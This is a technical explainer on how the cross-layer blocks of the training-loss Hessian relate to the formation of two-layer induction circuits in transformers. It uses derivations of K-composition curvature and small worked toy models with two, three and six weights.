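# Cross-layer Hessian blocks and the formation of multi-layer circuits in transformers

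## The induction circuit and the layer blocks of the Hessian

Transformers, the neural networks behind almost all current language models, are stacks of layers. Some of their abilities depend on a later layer using a result that an earlier one computed. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs, call a group of components that work together in this way a circuit. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. After the text "A B ... A", it makes "B" more likely to come next. It consists of one component in an early layer and another in a later layer, and it forms abruptly during training.

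The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the model's parameters. Optimizers, compression methods and methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data all use it. Most use a block-diagonal approximation, which sets to zero every entry that couples parameters in two different layers. This approximation seems a poor choice for circuits that exist only because two layers work together. Does it miss their formation, and do the discarded entries grow when the circuits form?

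### Attention heads and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Every layer computes an update and adds it to that vector. The running sum is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its value after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right),$$

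where $h_0$ is the embedding, the vector that stands for the token itself. $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the output of a small network that acts on each position separately. Only attention moves information between positions. Because every update lands in the same sum, a later layer receives whatever any earlier layer added.

Each attention head has query, key, value and output weight matrices. The head multiplies the vector at every position by the first three to get a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head averages the value vectors with those weights, multiplies the result by the output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. *Measuring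 Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses a shorthand from Elhage and colleagues, in which the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ determines where a head moves information from and $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what it moves.

### The circuit, step by step

Suppose the text begins with A and B, continues with other tokens, and then reaches A again. The model must predict what comes next.

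1. In an early layer, a previous-token head acts at the position of B. It attends to the position before, where A stands, and adds $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_A$ to the residual stream at B, with $e_A$ the embedding of A. The vector at B now contains B's own embedding plus a record that A came just before.
2. In a later layer, an induction head acts at the second A. Its query comes from $e_A$. The key at B's position comes from the whole vector there, including the record of A, so query and key match and the head attends to B.
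3. The value at that position carries B's embedding. The head's output therefore raises the model's score for B as the next token.

The match in the middle step is an instance of K-composition, in which a later head's keys depend on what an earlier head wrote. Leaving aside the scaling factor and the normalisation between layers, the part of the attention score that produces the match is

$$e_A^\top \, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}} \, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} \, e_A .$$

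This term is a product of weight matrices from two layers, so it is zero if either matrix is zero.

Yamagiwa and colleagues measured this fit in the weights of a trained two-layer, attention-only model. They compared the directions each first-layer head writes to with the directions each second-layer head's keys read from. The overlap was large for only two pairs of heads, each pairing one of the two strongest previous-token heads with the strongest induction head.

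### The transition in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, first described how the circuit appears during training. They defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, and raises that token's probability. The tokens are random so that the head can't rely on memorised word pairs. They tracked this behaviour and in-context learning through the training of 34 transformers, measuring in-context learning by how much lower the loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th.

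Induction heads formed and in-context learning increased within the same narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. For large models, this window falls perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through training. In-context learning was below 0.15 nats before the window (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms) and about 0.4 nats after it, where it stayed for the rest of training. The loss curve had a visible bump in the window, the only stretch of training where the curve was not convex. One-layer models formed no induction heads, had no bump in their loss curves, and showed little in-context learning at any point.

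Olsson and colleagues cautioned that a coincidence in time is weaker evidence for their large models, because they had only about 15 snapshots of each over the whole of training. They also raised the possibility that the window is when a model starts to compose layers through the residual stream in general, with induction heads as one of several results. If so, couplings between many pairs of components should change in the window, and a change in the Hessian's cross-layer entries would not by itself be a signature of the induction circuit.

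Later work has made the timing much more predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained small models with batch sizes from 4 to 512 sequences and context lengths from 4 to 2,048 tokens, and added published models of up to 7 billion parameters. They took the first bend in the curve of the induction score as the point of emergence. The number of training tokens at that point follows

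$$N = T \, B^{0.63} \, C^{0.38},$$

with $B$ the batch size, $C$ the context length and $T = e^{13.26}$, about 574,000. Predicted and observed values correlate at 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. The formula gives about 46 million tokens for 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and about 0.8 billion for 1,024 sequences of 2,048. A figure such as 2.5 billion tokens therefore belongs to a particular training set-up. The rule is also useful to anyone who wants to measure curvature during the transition, since it tells them where to save checkpoints, and it suggests that a small model will do.

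Whether induction heads form also depends on the data. In these experiments, they never formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Aoyama and colleagues controlled how often a pair "A B" was followed by another A, and how often B then followed that second A. Induction heads formed only if both rates were high enough, and none formed when B followed the second A in just 10% of cases.

For models with a billion active parameters, the timing is known less precisely. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) screened every head in three published models and found induction circuits by about 6 billion tokens in Pythia 1B, 23 billion in OLMo 1B and 20 billion in OLMoE. These are upper bounds. The earliest public OLMoE checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its circuit may have formed much earlier. Following one circuit through training is also difficult, because the heads in the circuit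 when it formed overlapped with those in the final model by only about a third. Someone who picks a pair of heads from the final model and looks up their Hessian entries at the transition may therefore be looking at the wrong pair.

The underlying change may be less abrupt than the curves suggest. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports that the training samples that most influence induction heads are spread evenly across training, with no cluster at the jump. The heads kept developing even when the experimenters masked 95% of the samples inside the transition window. These results suggest steady accumulation up to a threshold. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments that also support this view, in which many heads acquire induction-like behaviour gradually and only their combined effect rises sharply.

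### The blocks of the Hessian

Take a model with two layers, and let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be their parameters. Its Hessian divides into four blocks:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} H_{11} & H_{12} \\ H_{21} & H_{22} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \theta_i \, \partial \theta_j}.$$

$H_{11}$ and $H_{22}$ are the within-layer blocks. $H_{12}$ is the cross-layer block, and $H_{21}$ is its transpose. The same division works for any number of layers. *Inter-Layer Hessian Analysis of Neural Networks with DAG Architectures* (Bolshim and Kugaevskikh, 2026) describes it for networks with arbitrary connections.

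What each block does becomes visible when both layers change a little, by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. With $g_1$ and $g_2$ the gradients, the loss changes by approximately

$$g_1^\top \delta_1 + g_2^\top \delta_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_1^\top H_{11}\delta_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_2^\top H_{22}\delta_2 + \delta_1^\top H_{12}\,\delta_2 .$$

Subtracting the effect of changing layer 1 alone and the effect of changing layer 2 alone leaves only $\delta_1^\top H_{12}\,\delta_2$, so the cross-layer block gives the interaction between the layers to second order. Yusupov, Cherniuk and Frolov (2026), in *Scalable Kronecker-Fisher Approximation*, apply the same subtraction to much larger changes. They compress two kinds of layer together, then subtract the damage from compressing each kind alone.

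Methods discard this informative block because the full Hessian is too large to store or invert. A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with $10^{18}$ entries, and many uses need its inverse. Second-order optimizers multiply the gradient by an inverse curvature matrix to choose a better step. Influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one removed a training example, do the same with that example's gradient. Inverting a full matrix for $D$ parameters takes on the order of $D^3$ operations, while inverting the layers' blocks separately takes on the order of $\sum_i d_i^3$, where $d_i$ is the size of block $i$ (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025, *Better Hessians Matter*). For 50 layers of equal size, that is 2,500 times less work. K-FAC, a widely used approximation, keeps only the layers' blocks and then simplifies each one further. Compression methods that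 use curvature to decide which weights to remove or round face the same limit. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023), for instance, treats layers as independent because the full matrix grows with the square of the parameter count. An alternative is the Hessian-vector product, which multiplies the exact Hessian by a chosen vector without storing the matrix, but approximating an inverse this way often takes thousands of products.

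*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), which used block-diagonal curvature on models of up to 52 billion parameters, gives a well-known warning that influence functions would probably fail to capture the formation of complex circuits. The stated reason is that they describe only the neighbourhood of the trained parameters, which is a separate issue from the block-diagonal shortcut. Restoring the cross-layer blocks at the final checkpoint would not remove this limitation, because the circuit formed long before, elsewhere in parameter space.

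### Two claims that need separate evidence

The suspicion that block-diagonal curvature misses multi-layer circuits contains two claims, and people can easily slide from one to the other.

The representation claim is that within-layer blocks cannot represent how two layers jointly improve the loss. This follows almost directly from the algebra, because setting $H_{12}$ to zero removes the only second-order term that contains both $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$.

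The growth claim is that cross-layer blocks become larger at the transition. Only a calculation or measurement of how their size changes over time can settle it.

A network with two weights shows how the representation claim can hold while the growth claim fails. Hong and colleagues use a two-layer network with output $w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$ to show that a mixed derivative can be non-zero when both within-layer second derivatives of the output vanish. Drop the ReLU, fix the input at 1, and train the product $w_1 w_2$ to equal 1 with the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - w_1 w_2)^2$. The blocks are single numbers:

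$$H_{11} = w_2^2, \qquad H_{22} = w_1^2, \qquad H_{12} = 2 w_1 w_2 - 1 .$$

At $w_1 = w_2 = 0$, the gradient and both within-layer blocks are zero, so the loss is flat under the block-diagonal approximation. Raising either weight alone leaves the loss unchanged, but raising both lowers it, and this appears in the Hessian only through the cross-layer term $H_{12} = -1$.

When training starts from two equal, very small weights, the loss barely moves for a while, and then the product rises quickly towards 1 in a miniature transition. During that rise, $H_{12}$ goes from $-1$ through 0 to $+1$. Its size is the same at the end as at the start, but falls to zero when the product reaches one half, which is when the product is growing fastest. The sign changes because $H_{12}$ is the sum of a Gauss-Newton term, $w_1 w_2$, and a model-curvature term, $w_1 w_2 - 1$. These have opposite signs until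 training ends, and the Gauss-Newton term becomes the larger in size once the product passes one half.

The two-weight example proves only that the growth claim does not follow from the representation claim. In real transformers, the growth claim could fail in other ways. If the circuit accumulates steadily below a threshold, as *Mechanistic Data Attribution* suggests, the coupling may build up well before the loss drops. The within-layer blocks may grow as fast as the cross-layer block, leaving its relative size unchanged. Or the growth may be confined to one or two pairs of heads, like the overlap that Yamagiwa and colleagues found, and not show up in a total over all the parameters of two layers.

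The representation claim concerns only the curvature at one moment. In the example, $H_{11}$ equals $w_2^2$, so a within-layer block recomputed later in training changes as the other layer learns. The block reflects the circuit once the circuit exists, although it doesn't show the joint direction at the start. Omitting the cross-layer block also doesn't prevent a circuit from forming. Plain gradient descent doesn't use the Hessian, and away from the exact zero point, the gradient for each weight already depends on the value of the other.

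## What a cross-layer block contains

In the two-weight example, the cross-layer entry was the sum of two terms with opposite signs. The same split exists in any network, and it follows from the chain rule. Let $u$ be the model's outputs on one training example. For a language model these are the logits, the scores that a softmax turns into next-token probabilities. Let $\phi(u, y)$ be the loss when the correct answer is $y$. Three derivatives are needed:

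- $g = \partial \phi / \partial u$, the output errors.
- $H_u = \partial^2 \phi / \partial u^2$, the curvature of the loss in the outputs.
- $J_i = \partial u / \partial \theta_i$, the Jacobian of layer $i$, which converts a small change in that layer's parameters into a change in the outputs.

The gradient for layer $i$ is $\mathbb{E}[J_i^\top g]$, averaged over the data. Both $J_i$ and $g$ depend on the parameters of layer $j$, so differentiating again gives two terms:

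$$H_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[J_i^\top H_u J_j\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k g_k \frac{\partial^2 u_k}{\partial \theta_i\, \partial \theta_j}\right].$$

The first is the Gauss-Newton term and the second is the model-curvature term. With squared loss, $g$ is the prediction minus the target and $H_u$ is the identity matrix (up to a constant). With cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, $g = p - y$ and $H_u = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $y$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere.

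*Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps* (Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann, 2021) calls the two terms the outer-product Hessian and the functional Hessian. *Neglected Hessian Component Explains Mysteries in Sharpness Regularization* (Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi, 2024) calls the second term the nonlinear modeling error.

### What the two terms measure

Suppose layers $i$ and $j$ change by $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$. The Gauss-Newton term contributes $\mathbb{E}[(J_i\delta_i)^\top H_u (J_j\delta_j)]$ to the interaction, which is an inner product between the two resulting changes in the outputs. Hong and colleagues point out that it is large when the two layers change the outputs in similar ways. This can happen without a circuit. For example, two heads in different layers that both raise the score of "the" in the same contexts have a non-zero Gauss-Newton block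 even if neither uses the other's output.

The model-curvature term contains $\partial^2 u / \partial\theta_i \partial\theta_j$, the derivative of $J_i$ with respect to $\theta_j$. It measures how a change in layer $j$ alters the effect of layer $i$'s parameters on the outputs. This derivative is zero if the two layers only add separate contributions to the logits, so it is the part of the block specific to composition. The errors $g$ weight it, so it contributes to the block only where the altered effect would make a wrong prediction better or worse.

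Deep linear networks show the contrast exactly. Singh and colleagues analyse $F(x) = W_L \cdots W_1 x$ with squared loss. When the weight matrices change by $\Delta W_1, \dots, \Delta W_L$, these changes enter the product of the Gauss-Newton term with the change vector only through the sum

$$\bar\Delta = \sum_{l} W_L \cdots W_{l+1}\, \Delta W_l\, W_{l-1} \cdots W_1 ,$$

which is the first-order change in the network's overall input-output map. Two sets of changes with the same $\bar\Delta$ give the same result, whichever layers they are in. The model-curvature term has no such summary. It treats changes upstream and downstream of a layer differently, and it depends on how the errors correlate with the inputs. With two layers, the two contributions to the interaction are

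$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\Delta W_2 W_1 x)^\top (W_2\, \Delta W_1 x)\right] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[(F(x) - y)^\top \Delta W_2\, \Delta W_1\, x\right].$$

If both weight matrices are zero, the first vanishes. The second remains as long as the errors correlate with the inputs.

There is also a limit on how large the Gauss-Newton term can be. For a loss that is convex in the outputs, such as squared loss or cross-entropy, the full Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ has no negative curvature. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

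$$(\delta_i^\top G_{ij}\, \delta_j)^2 \le (\delta_i^\top G_{ii}\, \delta_i)(\delta_j^\top G_{jj}\, \delta_j).$$

So the Gauss-Newton term can connect two changes only if each one by itself affects the outputs to first order. The model-curvature term has no such restriction, and it accounted for the whole interaction at the start of the two-weight example.

Many practical methods drop the model-curvature term before they drop the cross-layer blocks. Dauphin and colleagues show that the Gauss-Newton matrix is the Hessian that results from replacing the model with its first-order approximation. They describe this matrix as information about exploiting the features a model already has, and the model-curvature term as information about exploring new ones. They also show that the model-curvature term averages to zero if the labels are sampled from the model's own predictions, as they are in the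 Fisher matrix, which K-FAC approximates. Putting the cross-layer blocks back into a Fisher or Gauss-Newton matrix would therefore restore the overlap between layers, but not the term that describes composition.

### Piecewise-linear networks and softmax attention

In a deep linear network, the output is linear in each weight matrix when the others are fixed. The output's second derivative with respect to any single matrix is therefore zero, and the model-curvature term lies entirely in the blocks that connect different matrices. Singh and colleagues derived these blocks explicitly. Later papers call the pattern block-hollow because the diagonal blocks are zero.

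The pattern also holds in ReLU networks, except at points where a unit switches on or off. While no unit switches, the network's output is linear in each weight matrix separately. The within-layer blocks of the true Hessian are then exactly the Gauss-Newton blocks, and a block-diagonal approximation discards all of the model curvature.

The cross-layer part remains because a layer's output $Wf$ is the product of its weights $W$ and its input $f$, which depends on the earlier layers. The output is linear in $W$ and in $f$ separately, but its mixed derivative is not zero. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh warn that measuring curvature only with respect to activations can miss this. The model curvature can be zero with respect to activations and still be nonzero with respect to the parameters.

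The exception for switching points can matter during training. Dauphin and colleagues studied a family of smooth activations that approach ReLU as a parameter $\beta$ grows. The activation's second derivative becomes a taller and narrower spike within about $1/\beta$ of the switching point, but its integral stays the same. A Hessian computed at one point of a ReLU network almost always misses this spike, while a training step of finite size can cross it.

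They also tested whether the model-curvature term affects training. They trained image classifiers with a penalty on the size of the gradient, which brings a Hessian-gradient product into each update. Without the penalty, ReLU networks and networks with GELU, a smooth alternative, both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. As they strengthened the penalty, accuracy rose for GELU up to a strength of 0.1 and fell for ReLU. Giving ReLU an artificial second derivative nearly closed the gap, and setting GELU's second derivative to zero made it perform about as badly as ReLU. This is good evidence that model curvature matters for some training methods, but not that composition between layers does, because the experiment changed only terms that contain the activation's second derivative. The ReLU networks' accuracy fell even though their cross-layer blocks still had the product-of-weights part.

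Attention doesn't fit the block-hollow pattern. Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2025), in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, derived the Hessian of one self-attention layer,

$$F(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{X W_Q W_K^\top X^\top}{\sqrt{d_K}}\right) X W_V ,$$

where each row of $X$ is the vector at one token position. The output is linear in $W_V$, so the value matrix's own block has no model curvature. The attention scores are linear in $W_Q$, but the softmax applied to them is not, so the query matrix's own block contains a model-curvature term with the softmax's second derivatives. The key matrix is in the same position. When Ormaniec and colleagues removed the softmax, these terms disappeared and the block-hollow pattern returned.

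However, the blocks in both papers correspond to single weight matrices, and a transformer layer contains several matrices that are multiplied together. The attention scores depend on the product of queries and keys, the head's output depends on the product of attention weights and values, and the MLP applies two matrices in sequence. A within-layer block that covers a whole transformer layer therefore contains model curvature from all of these products, with or without softmax.

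Layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position, adds more model curvature. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh trained six-layer ReLU networks on images and measured the ratio of model curvature to Gauss-Newton curvature in activation space. The ratio was below $10^{-7}$ without layer normalisation and, after training, about 0.2 with it. They also trained a single attention head on synthetic data. In the block between its queries and keys, the Gauss-Newton part was less than 2% of the size of the full block. One would expect model curvature to be large in this case, because the model still had more than half of its initial error.

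In a transformer, model curvature and cross-layer curvature partly overlap. A block-diagonal approximation to the exact Hessian keeps the interaction between a head's queries and keys but drops the interaction between those keys and an earlier head.

### The mixed derivative for K-composition

The induction circuit needs exactly this lost interaction. Take a two-layer model with attention only, and leave out normalisation and all heads except the two in the circuit. Let $x_r$ be the embedding at position $r$, including any information about position. Write $O$ and $V$ for the output and value matrices of the previous-token head, and $\alpha_{sr}$ for the attention it pays from position $s$ to position $r$. After the first layer, the residual stream at position $s$ is

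$$h_s = x_s + \sum_r \alpha_{sr}\, O V x_r .$$

Write $Q$ and $K$ for the query and key matrices of the induction head. Its score from the current position $t$ to an earlier position $s$ is

$$S_{ts} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\, h_t^\top Q^\top K\, h_s .$$

Since $h_t$ and $h_s$ each have two parts, the score is a sum of four terms. One uses only the raw embeddings. The other three involve the previous-token head through the query, the key or both. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, introduced the names Q-composition and K-composition for the first two of these. The K-composition term is

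$$C_{ts} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_r \alpha_{sr}\; x_t^\top Q^\top K\, O V\, x_r .$$

When $r$ is the position just before $s$ and $x_t$ and $x_r$ are both the embedding of A, this is the match that makes the induction head attend to B.

Now change $K$ in the second layer by $\Delta K$ and $V$ in the first layer by $\Delta V$. The mixed derivative of the score is

$$D_{ts} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_r \alpha_{sr}\; x_t^\top Q^\top \Delta K\, O\, \Delta V\, x_r .$$

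$K$ and $V$ themselves have dropped out, so the derivative can be non-zero before either has learned anything. The other factors remain. The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| Second-layer matrix | First-layer part | Factors that must be non-zero |
|---|---|---|
| $K$ | $V$ | $Q$, $O$, $\alpha$ |
| $K$ | $O$ | $Q$, $V$, $\alpha$ |
| $Q$ | $V$ | $K$, $O$, $\alpha$ |
| $Q$ | $O$ | $K$, $V$, $\alpha$ |
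| $K$ | attention pattern | $Q$, $OV$, and the derivative of $\alpha$ |
| $Q$ | attention pattern | $K$, $OV$, and the derivative of $\alpha$ |

The mixed derivative describes how much a joint change to the weights would add, whereas the composition score that Yamagiwa and colleagues discuss describes composition already present in the weights. That score is the norm of the product $Q^\top K\, O V$ divided by the norms of $Q^\top K$ and $OV$.

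The Hessian concerns the loss, so the score still has to reach the outputs. Let $a_{ts}$ be the induction head's attention weights, and let $R$ be the product of its value matrix, its output matrix and the unembedding matrix, which turns residual-stream vectors into logits. Raising $S_{ts}$ slightly changes the logits at position $t$ in the direction $a_{ts} R (h_s - \bar h_t)$, where $\bar h_t = \sum_s a_{ts} h_s$ is the average vector under the current attention. The contribution of K-composition to the model-curvature term between $K$ and $V$ is therefore

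$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t,s} g_t^\top R\,(h_s - \bar h_t)\; a_{ts}\, D_{ts}\right].$$

For this to be non-zero, several things have to hold at once:

- **The model makes errors where copying would help.** Before the circuit forms, the model gives B too little probability after the second A, so the entry of $g_t$ for B tends to be negative.
- **The induction head can already copy.** $R$ has to turn the vector at B's position into a higher logit for B. If the head's value or output matrix is zero, better attention makes no difference.
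- **The attention is not yet settled.** If nearly all of it falls on $s$, then $h_s$ and $\bar h_t$ are almost equal and their difference vanishes. If almost none does, $a_{ts}$ is close to zero.
- **The remaining parts of the match exist.** $Q$ and $O$ are non-zero, and the previous-token head pays some attention to the position before $s$. Uniform attention is enough for a small effect.
- **The data contain repeats.** The average depends on $x_t$ and $x_r$ being related at the positions where attending to $s$ would reduce the error. Without repeated patterns, the contributions largely cancel.

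When all of these conditions hold and the joint change improves the match, the contribution is negative, so the two changes together lower the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects.

The same block contains two other contributions. One comes from the curvature of the softmax when both layers shift the attention scores. The other comes from the first layer also changing the vectors that the induction head copies, which changes the effect of moving attention. A non-zero model-curvature term between these heads therefore shows that the layers interact, but not that they do so through K-composition.

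Unlike in the two-weight example, the path from the repeated token to the correct logit runs through a product of six trained matrices: $Q$, $K$, $O$, $V$ and the induction head's own value and output matrices. If all six are zero, every second derivative of that product is also zero. If they all have a small size $\varepsilon$, the K-composition contribution to the block between $K$ and $V$ is of order $\varepsilon^4$, because four of the six matrices remain in it. The block grows as those four grow, provided that the errors persist. This is a reason to expect the block to grow before the loss falls.

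The within-layer blocks contain many of the same factors, so this isn't a reason to expect relative growth. It doesn't make the growth easy to see either, because each head also has a direct effect outside the circuit. The previous-token head writes directly to the logits, and the induction head attends based on raw embeddings. The Gauss-Newton overlap between these two effects is also of order $\varepsilon^4$, though it is unrelated to the circuit.

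### After the task is learned

The model-curvature term contains the output errors, so it vanishes if the model predicts every label perfectly. A language model never does, because the next token is usually uncertain. But the term also vanishes, apart from sampling noise, if the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies in each context. The second derivatives of the outputs depend on the context and not on which token came next, so only the average error in each context matters, and matching the frequencies makes that average zero.

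Before the induction circuit forms, the errors on repeated patterns are systematic, and they add up. Afterwards they should be much smaller on average, and this part of the block should fade. A small gradient doesn't guarantee that this part is small. On a loss plateau, the gradient can be close to zero while systematic errors remain, because no layer can correct them alone.

The Gauss-Newton term doesn't contain $g$, so it may remain. Once the circuit works, improving either $K$ or $V$ strengthens the same match and raises the same logit, so their effects on the outputs overlap and the Gauss-Newton interaction is positive. With squared loss, $H_u$ does not make this term shrink. With cross-entropy, the diagonal entries of $H_u$ are $p(1-p)$, which approach zero as the predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1. Hong and colleagues cite earlier work that uses this factor to explain why cross-layer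 and other off-diagonal entries can shrink during training (a large number of output classes is a separate reason). Both terms should therefore fade in a synthetic task where B always follows the second A. In ordinary text, where a repeat makes B likely but not certain, more of the Gauss-Newton term should remain.

Sharp attention can still remove the cross-layer block. Ormaniec and colleagues express the query and key blocks in terms of central moments of the token vectors under the attention weights: the second in the Gauss-Newton term, and also the third in the model-curvature term. Both moments are zero when a head attends to a single token. A very sharp induction head therefore has little curvature in its query and key matrices, and little curvature connecting them to an earlier layer. The circuit's cross-layer block could grow while the circuit forms and shrink once the circuit works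 well. A small block at the end of training would then be weak evidence of how the circuit formed.

Results from much simpler networks give some support to the general pattern. Hong and colleagues trained small fully connected networks with tanh activations to recognise handwritten digits. Over training, the share of the Hessian outside the Gauss-Newton term fell sharply and then levelled off, while the cross-layer share of the Gauss-Newton term fell only slightly. These networks have no attention and no induction circuit, so the result supports the argument about errors but doesn't test the one about sharp attention.

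### Which blocks the published formulas cover

Ormaniec and colleagues give exact formulas for the blocks between the query, key and value matrices of one attention layer with squared loss. Their results also apply to the last layer of a deeper attention network if the input $X$ is the previous layer's output, but they treat $X$ as fixed. In K-composition, the first layer affects the induction head only by changing $X$, the vectors the head reads. Their formulas don't include the mixed derivative for this effect, taken once in the second layer's weights and once in its input. They name a multi-layer version as a possible extension.

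Their results do help in deciding where to look. In the Gauss-Newton term, the query block scales with the sixth power of $X$ and the value block with the second. In a single GPT-2 block trained with cross-entropy on digit addition, the query block grew at close to the fifth power and the value block at close to the second. At initialisation, when the entries of $X$ are small, the entries of the query block were about a hundred times smaller than those of the value block. The norm of a whole-layer block may therefore mostly reflect the value matrices, while K-composition changes the query and key matrices. Placing layer normalisation before the attention, as many current models do, made the growth rates much more similar.

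Petrov, Kiselev and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Curvature Gap*, extend the formulas to one full transformer block with single-head attention, a ReLU feed-forward network, residual connections and two layer normalisations. The block has five weight matrices, so the Hessian has 25 blocks, one for each ordered pair of matrices. Their expression for the second derivative of the transformer block's output has one part from products of weights and another from the curvature of layer normalisation. When they checked it against automatic differentiation, the relative error was $1.6 \times 10^{-7}$, though they also used automatic differentiation for the softmax second derivatives.

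Petrov and colleagues call the first part "inter-layer interaction", but by layers they mean the attention and feed-forward parts of a single transformer layer in the usual sense. Their Hessian blocks between attention and feed-forward weights describe an earlier component that changes the input of a later one. However, the later component acts on each position separately and has no keys, so none of the 25 blocks contains K-composition.

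Neither derivation, then, reaches two successive transformer layers. A general formula that does is available from Bolshim and Kugaevskikh, who build on calculus for neural-network Hessians that goes back to the 1990s. For an earlier component $w$ and a later component $v$ with separate parameters, it reduces to

$$H_{vw} = A_v^\top H^f_{vw} A_w + \sum_{p} M_{v,p}\, \mathcal{J}_{p \leftarrow w}\, A_w .$$

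$A_v$ and $A_w$ are the derivatives of each component's output with respect to its parameters, and $H^f_{vw}$ is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the two outputs. The sum runs over the inputs $p$ of the later component, $v$. $\mathcal{J}_{p \leftarrow w}$ gives the effect of $w$'s output on $p$, and $M_{v,p}$ is the error-weighted second derivative of $v$'s output with respect to its parameters and $p$. If $v$ computes the induction head's keys and $w$ is the output of the previous-token head, the $M$ term contains the K-composition derivative above. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh applied their measures to fully connected and convolutional networks and to the single attention head, but not to two transformer layers in sequence.

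## Small models in which the blocks can be calculated

In a model with only a few parameters, one can write down every entry of the Hessian and follow it through training. The examples below, with two, three and six weights, are worked out from the algebra and are not published results.

### Products of two, three and six weights

The two-weight model from the introduction has the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - ab)^2$. Weights that start equal stay equal under gradient descent, so we can call both $s$. The cross-layer Hessian entry is then $2s^2 - 1$, and each within-layer entry is $s^2$.

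| $s$ | Loss, as a share of its value at $s = 0$ | Cross-layer entry | Within-layer entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | −1 | 0 |
| 0.577 (loss falls fastest) | 44% | −0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.707 | 25% | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |

The block-diagonal approximation misses the escape direction at $s = 0$. The cross-layer entry has its full size from the start and shrinks as the loss begins to fall, so it doesn't grow ahead of the transition.

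Adding a third weight changes this. When $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$ and all three weights equal $s$, the cross-layer entry between any two weights is $s(2s^3 - 1)$, and each within-layer entry is $s^4$.

| $s$ | Loss, as a share of its value at $s = 0$ | Cross-layer entry | Within-layer entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.8% | −0.100 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 77% | −0.375 | 0.0625 |
| 0.737 (loss falls fastest) | 36% | −0.147 | 0.295 |
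| 0.794 | 25% | 0 | 0.397 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 1 |

Here the entry nearly quadruples in magnitude while most of the loss remains. It is most negative at $s = 0.5$, passes through zero soon after the loss falls fastest, and ends at 1. If only its magnitude were plotted, the curve would rise, fall to zero in the middle of the transition, and rise again. Someone with few checkpoints could easily have one near the zero and conclude that the coupling had vanished.

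For $n$ equal weights, the cross-layer entry is $s^{n-2}(2s^n - 1)$ and the within-layer entry is $s^{2n-2}$. The K-composition path from the repeated token to the correct logit runs through six trained matrices, so $n = 6$ is perhaps the closest analogue. As $s$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the size of the cross-layer entry grows about 600-fold, from 0.0001 to 0.06, while the loss falls by only 3%. Most of this growth comes late, because $s$ is below 0.2 for about 94% of the time it takes to rise from 0.1 to 0.5. So whether the entry grows before the transition depends on how many small factors are multiplied together.

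It also depends on whether coupling is measured in absolute or relative terms. The coupling ratio is the size of the cross-layer entry divided by the geometric mean of the two within-layer entries. In the three-weight example, this ratio is 998 at $s = 0.1$, 6 at $s = 0.5$, 0.5 at the steepest fall and 1 at the end. The absolute coupling grows over the first part of training while the relative coupling falls sharply, because the within-layer entries start out much smaller than the cross-layer entry.

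### When a falling loss speeds up

The numbers at the steepest fall follow a general rule. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the loss falls at the rate $\lVert g \rVert^2$, where $g$ is the full gradient. This rate changes according to

$$\frac{d}{dt}\lVert g \rVert^2 = -2\, g^\top H g .$$

The loss falls at an increasing rate only while the curvature along the gradient is negative, and it falls fastest when that curvature reaches zero. In the examples, the within-layer and cross-layer contributions to the curvature cancel at this point. With two weights, each within-layer entry is 0.33 and each cross-layer entry is −0.33. With three weights, there are twice as many cross-layer entries as within-layer entries, so each cross-layer entry is minus half of a within-layer entry.

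The within-layer entries in these examples are never negative, so all of the acceleration comes from the cross-layer entries. The same is true of deep linear and ReLU networks with one weight matrix per layer and a loss that is convex in the outputs, because their within-layer blocks contain only the Gauss-Newton term (for ReLU, as long as no unit switches on or off).

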